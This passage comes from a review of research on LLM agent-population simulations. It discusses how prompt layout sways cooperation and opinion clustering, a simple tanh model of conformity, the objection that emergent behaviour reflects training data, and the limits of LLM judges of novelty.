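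The October paper gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points, with 30 runs per version:

| What varied | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the agent's description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Wording of the game's rules | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Layout of the record of past rounds | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

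(* Not statistically significant.)

Interaction increased the effect of layout in three of the four models and slightly reduced it in the fourth, DeepSeek-V3.2. Switching from prose to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points when it played against simple fixed programs, compared with 75 when it played a copy of itself. This makes sense, since both copies received the less cooperative version and each could respond to the other's defections.

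Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation. They tried three starting networks that differed modestly in how often like-minded agents were connected. The share of interactions between like-minded agents was 46% in the least clustered network and 54% in the other two, so most interactions crossed opinion groups only in the least clustered one. The share ranged from 69% to 76% depending on which opinion group held the best-connected positions. Raising the number of recommended posts from five to ten increased the share from 54% to 57%.

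In the May paper, how often agents were active made no significant difference with GPT-5.2, but in the October paper it did in all four models, so a single robustness check is not conclusive. The October paper also compared writing the GPT-5.2 agents' descriptions in prose and in bullet points. Agents chose the same kind of action, such as replying or reposting, in both formats 99.7% of the time, but directed it at the same agent only 55% of the time. The prose version ended with noticeably less clustering by opinion, a change that counting actions alone would not have revealed.

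Some changes in outcome are appropriate, however. Who talks to whom should depend on a network's starting links but not on the layout of a description. Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel (2026) call this combination selective robustness in *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents*. A result should stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not, and move in the expected direction when something relevant changes in the simulated world.

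Ye and colleagues accept that every scientific method is sensitive to some choices, but say that other fields have developed routine checks for theirs. Since nobody can test every choice, they recommend starting with those most likely to produce the claimed effect and using several models. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), success in reproducing known human effects depended on the model and the wording of the prompt, but not on the number of agents or the amount of background information.

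Some behaviours persist when the prompt is reworded. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), agents chose between two opinions after seeing what other agents had chosen. All three models tended to follow the majority under each of five prompt introductions, and the probability of choosing an opinion always rose along the same kind of S-shaped curve as more of the other agents held it. But the steepness of the curve varied, which can determine what happens to the population.

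A simplified version shows how. Let m be the share of agents with opinion A minus the share with opinion B, and suppose that each round gives

m′ = tanh(βm)

where β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If β is 0.9, any majority shrinks until the population is evenly split. If β is 1.1, a lasting majority of about 75% forms, and early chance events decide which opinion it holds. A new introduction that moved β from 0.9 to 1.1 would barely change a single agent's answers, but it would turn a divided population into one with a stable majority. The tendency to conform would be robust even though the collective outcome was not.

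### Does order drawn from training count?

Barrie and Törnberg cite the models' knowledge of coordination games to argue that claims of emergence in general are very hard to defend without control over the training data. If the training data describes how such games end, the agents may be repeating published findings, and the results would look the same as those of a population that organized itself.

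Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who designed the naming game, answer this objection in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. Knowing that players tend to agree does not tell an agent which letter the others will choose. When the researchers asked, every model answered as if it were playing against a single partner. An agent with one partner should keep the first letter that works, but if all agents did so, different pairs would keep different letters and the population would never agree. Small groups of agents that always chose a different letter could also overturn an established one, which should not happen if agents were repeating behavior memorized in training.

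The last point is the most convincing because it involves an intervention, in which changing what some agents did changed what the rest did. The reply does not show that training was unimportant, but its argument does not depend on that. Training probably explains why agents try to match and why they favour some letters, while interaction explains how a whole population comes to use the same letter.

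The argument from training therefore does not separate where the content of a behaviour came from and whether interaction caused the behaviour to spread or persist. GPT-5's descriptions of shapes came from training, and interaction contributed little to their similarity. In the arithmetic experiment, the habit of saving notes also came from training and the prompt, but agents solved the joint task only when they could read one another's notes. Wu and colleagues mention an older example, Craig Reynolds's simulated birds of 1987, which follow three simple rules. Reynolds supplied the rules, but the birds form a flock by responding to one another.

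We also can't generally say what percentage of a result came from the prompt rather than from interaction. GPT-6 Astra's coordination needed both the shared store and the advice to look again, so removing either would eliminate nearly the whole effect. A better experiment would vary both and report all four combinations.

The objection is stronger against claims of open-endedness. A population that copies a constitution from the model's training text may organize itself around it, but it did not invent the idea of a constitution. If all its structures come from human writing, it may stop producing new ones once it has used those in the training text. To test this, researchers need a way to tell whether an artifact is new.

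### Can language models judge novelty?

Populations of agents produce too much text for people to read, so researchers often ask another model to judge what is new. The evidence on these judges is discouraging, though it comes mainly from tests on scientific ideas. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of research ideas and asked which was more novel. Telling a model that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs. It could also shift accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, and it made one judge more accurate and another less. The models were less reliable at choosing between two ideas when a model had written one of them, and models write all the artifacts in an agent population. Extra reasoning and access to related papers helped little.

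LLM judges may also be too generous. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), they rated model-written research questions as highly novel and preferred them to human-written ones, while experts preferred the human-written questions. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), no model correctly placed any idea in the lowest of five novelty categories. The judge in TerraLingua did use the bottom of its scale, giving most artifacts a score of zero, but it assessed novelty within one run rather than against all human writing.

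When real novelty is rare, even a fairly accurate judge can report more false novelties than real ones. Suppose 20 of 10,000 artifacts are new, and a judge detects 90% of them but wrongly accepts 1% of the others. It will report 18 real novelties and about 100 false ones. Very high novelty scores were so rare in TerraLingua's standard world that a small error rate could account for all of them.

Researchers could estimate that error rate by hiding reworded copies of old artifacts among the new ones and counting how many the judge accepts. They could also repeat the scoring with several prompts and models, and have people read a random sample. Even then, a judge's score would not measure whether agents use an artifact. Researchers can look for use in records of what later agents read, copy and change, and can test it directly by removing an artifact to see whether later work suffers.
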